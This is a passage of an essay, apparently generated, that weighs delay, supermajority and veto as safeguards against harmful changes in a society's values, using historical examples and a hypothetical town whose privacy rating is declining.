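| Veto the change | Society loses it until someone lifts or breaks the veto | None if people obey the veto |

Norway uses something like the second power to protect its central bank. The government may instruct the bank but must inform parliament when it does, which makes interference politically awkward but doesn't prevent it.

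Constitutions commonly use delay as a safeguard. In Sweden, two successive parliaments have to pass an amendment. But delay can do great harm to the people a reform would help. Britain's abolition act of 1833 covered about 800,000 enslaved people, so a five-year delay would have meant another four million years of enslavement in total. In the town, a five-year delay would let the privacy rating fall by almost another 7 points. The delay would be useful only if residents spent it getting evidence from outside, for instance by inviting the visitor.

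Requiring a larger majority may block moral reforms, which often begin with many opponents, and still let through a corrupted change that almost everyone shares. In June 1864, the US House of Representatives voted for the Thirteenth Amendment, to abolish slavery, by 93 to 65. That was 59 per cent, short of the two-thirds it needed, and the amendment didn't pass the House until the following January, by 119 to 56. The town's residents could easily meet a two-thirds requirement, since 95 per cent of them approve of their new attitude to privacy.

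The requirement itself must also be hard to change. A Polish law once required a two-thirds majority in parliament to overrule the constitutional court, but Elster points out that a simple majority could change that law. The town could likewise abolish its archive's powers by an ordinary vote unless the charter prevented it.

The best argument for a veto is that some corruptions might be permanent, in which case their harm could far exceed 3.6 times the good of an average improvement. But if nobody can lift the veto, its mistakes are permanent too. At the American constitutional convention of 1787, one delegate who hated paper money still opposed banning it because he couldn't foresee every emergency. He thought such a ban might have made the last war impossible to fight.

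A veto is therefore easiest to defend if it covers only a short list of acts that would stop later people from correcting mistakes, such as abolishing elections or destroying the archive. It would cover the events of 1933 but not votes for women or the abolition of slavery. But it also wouldn't cover the fall in the town's rating from 80 to 40.
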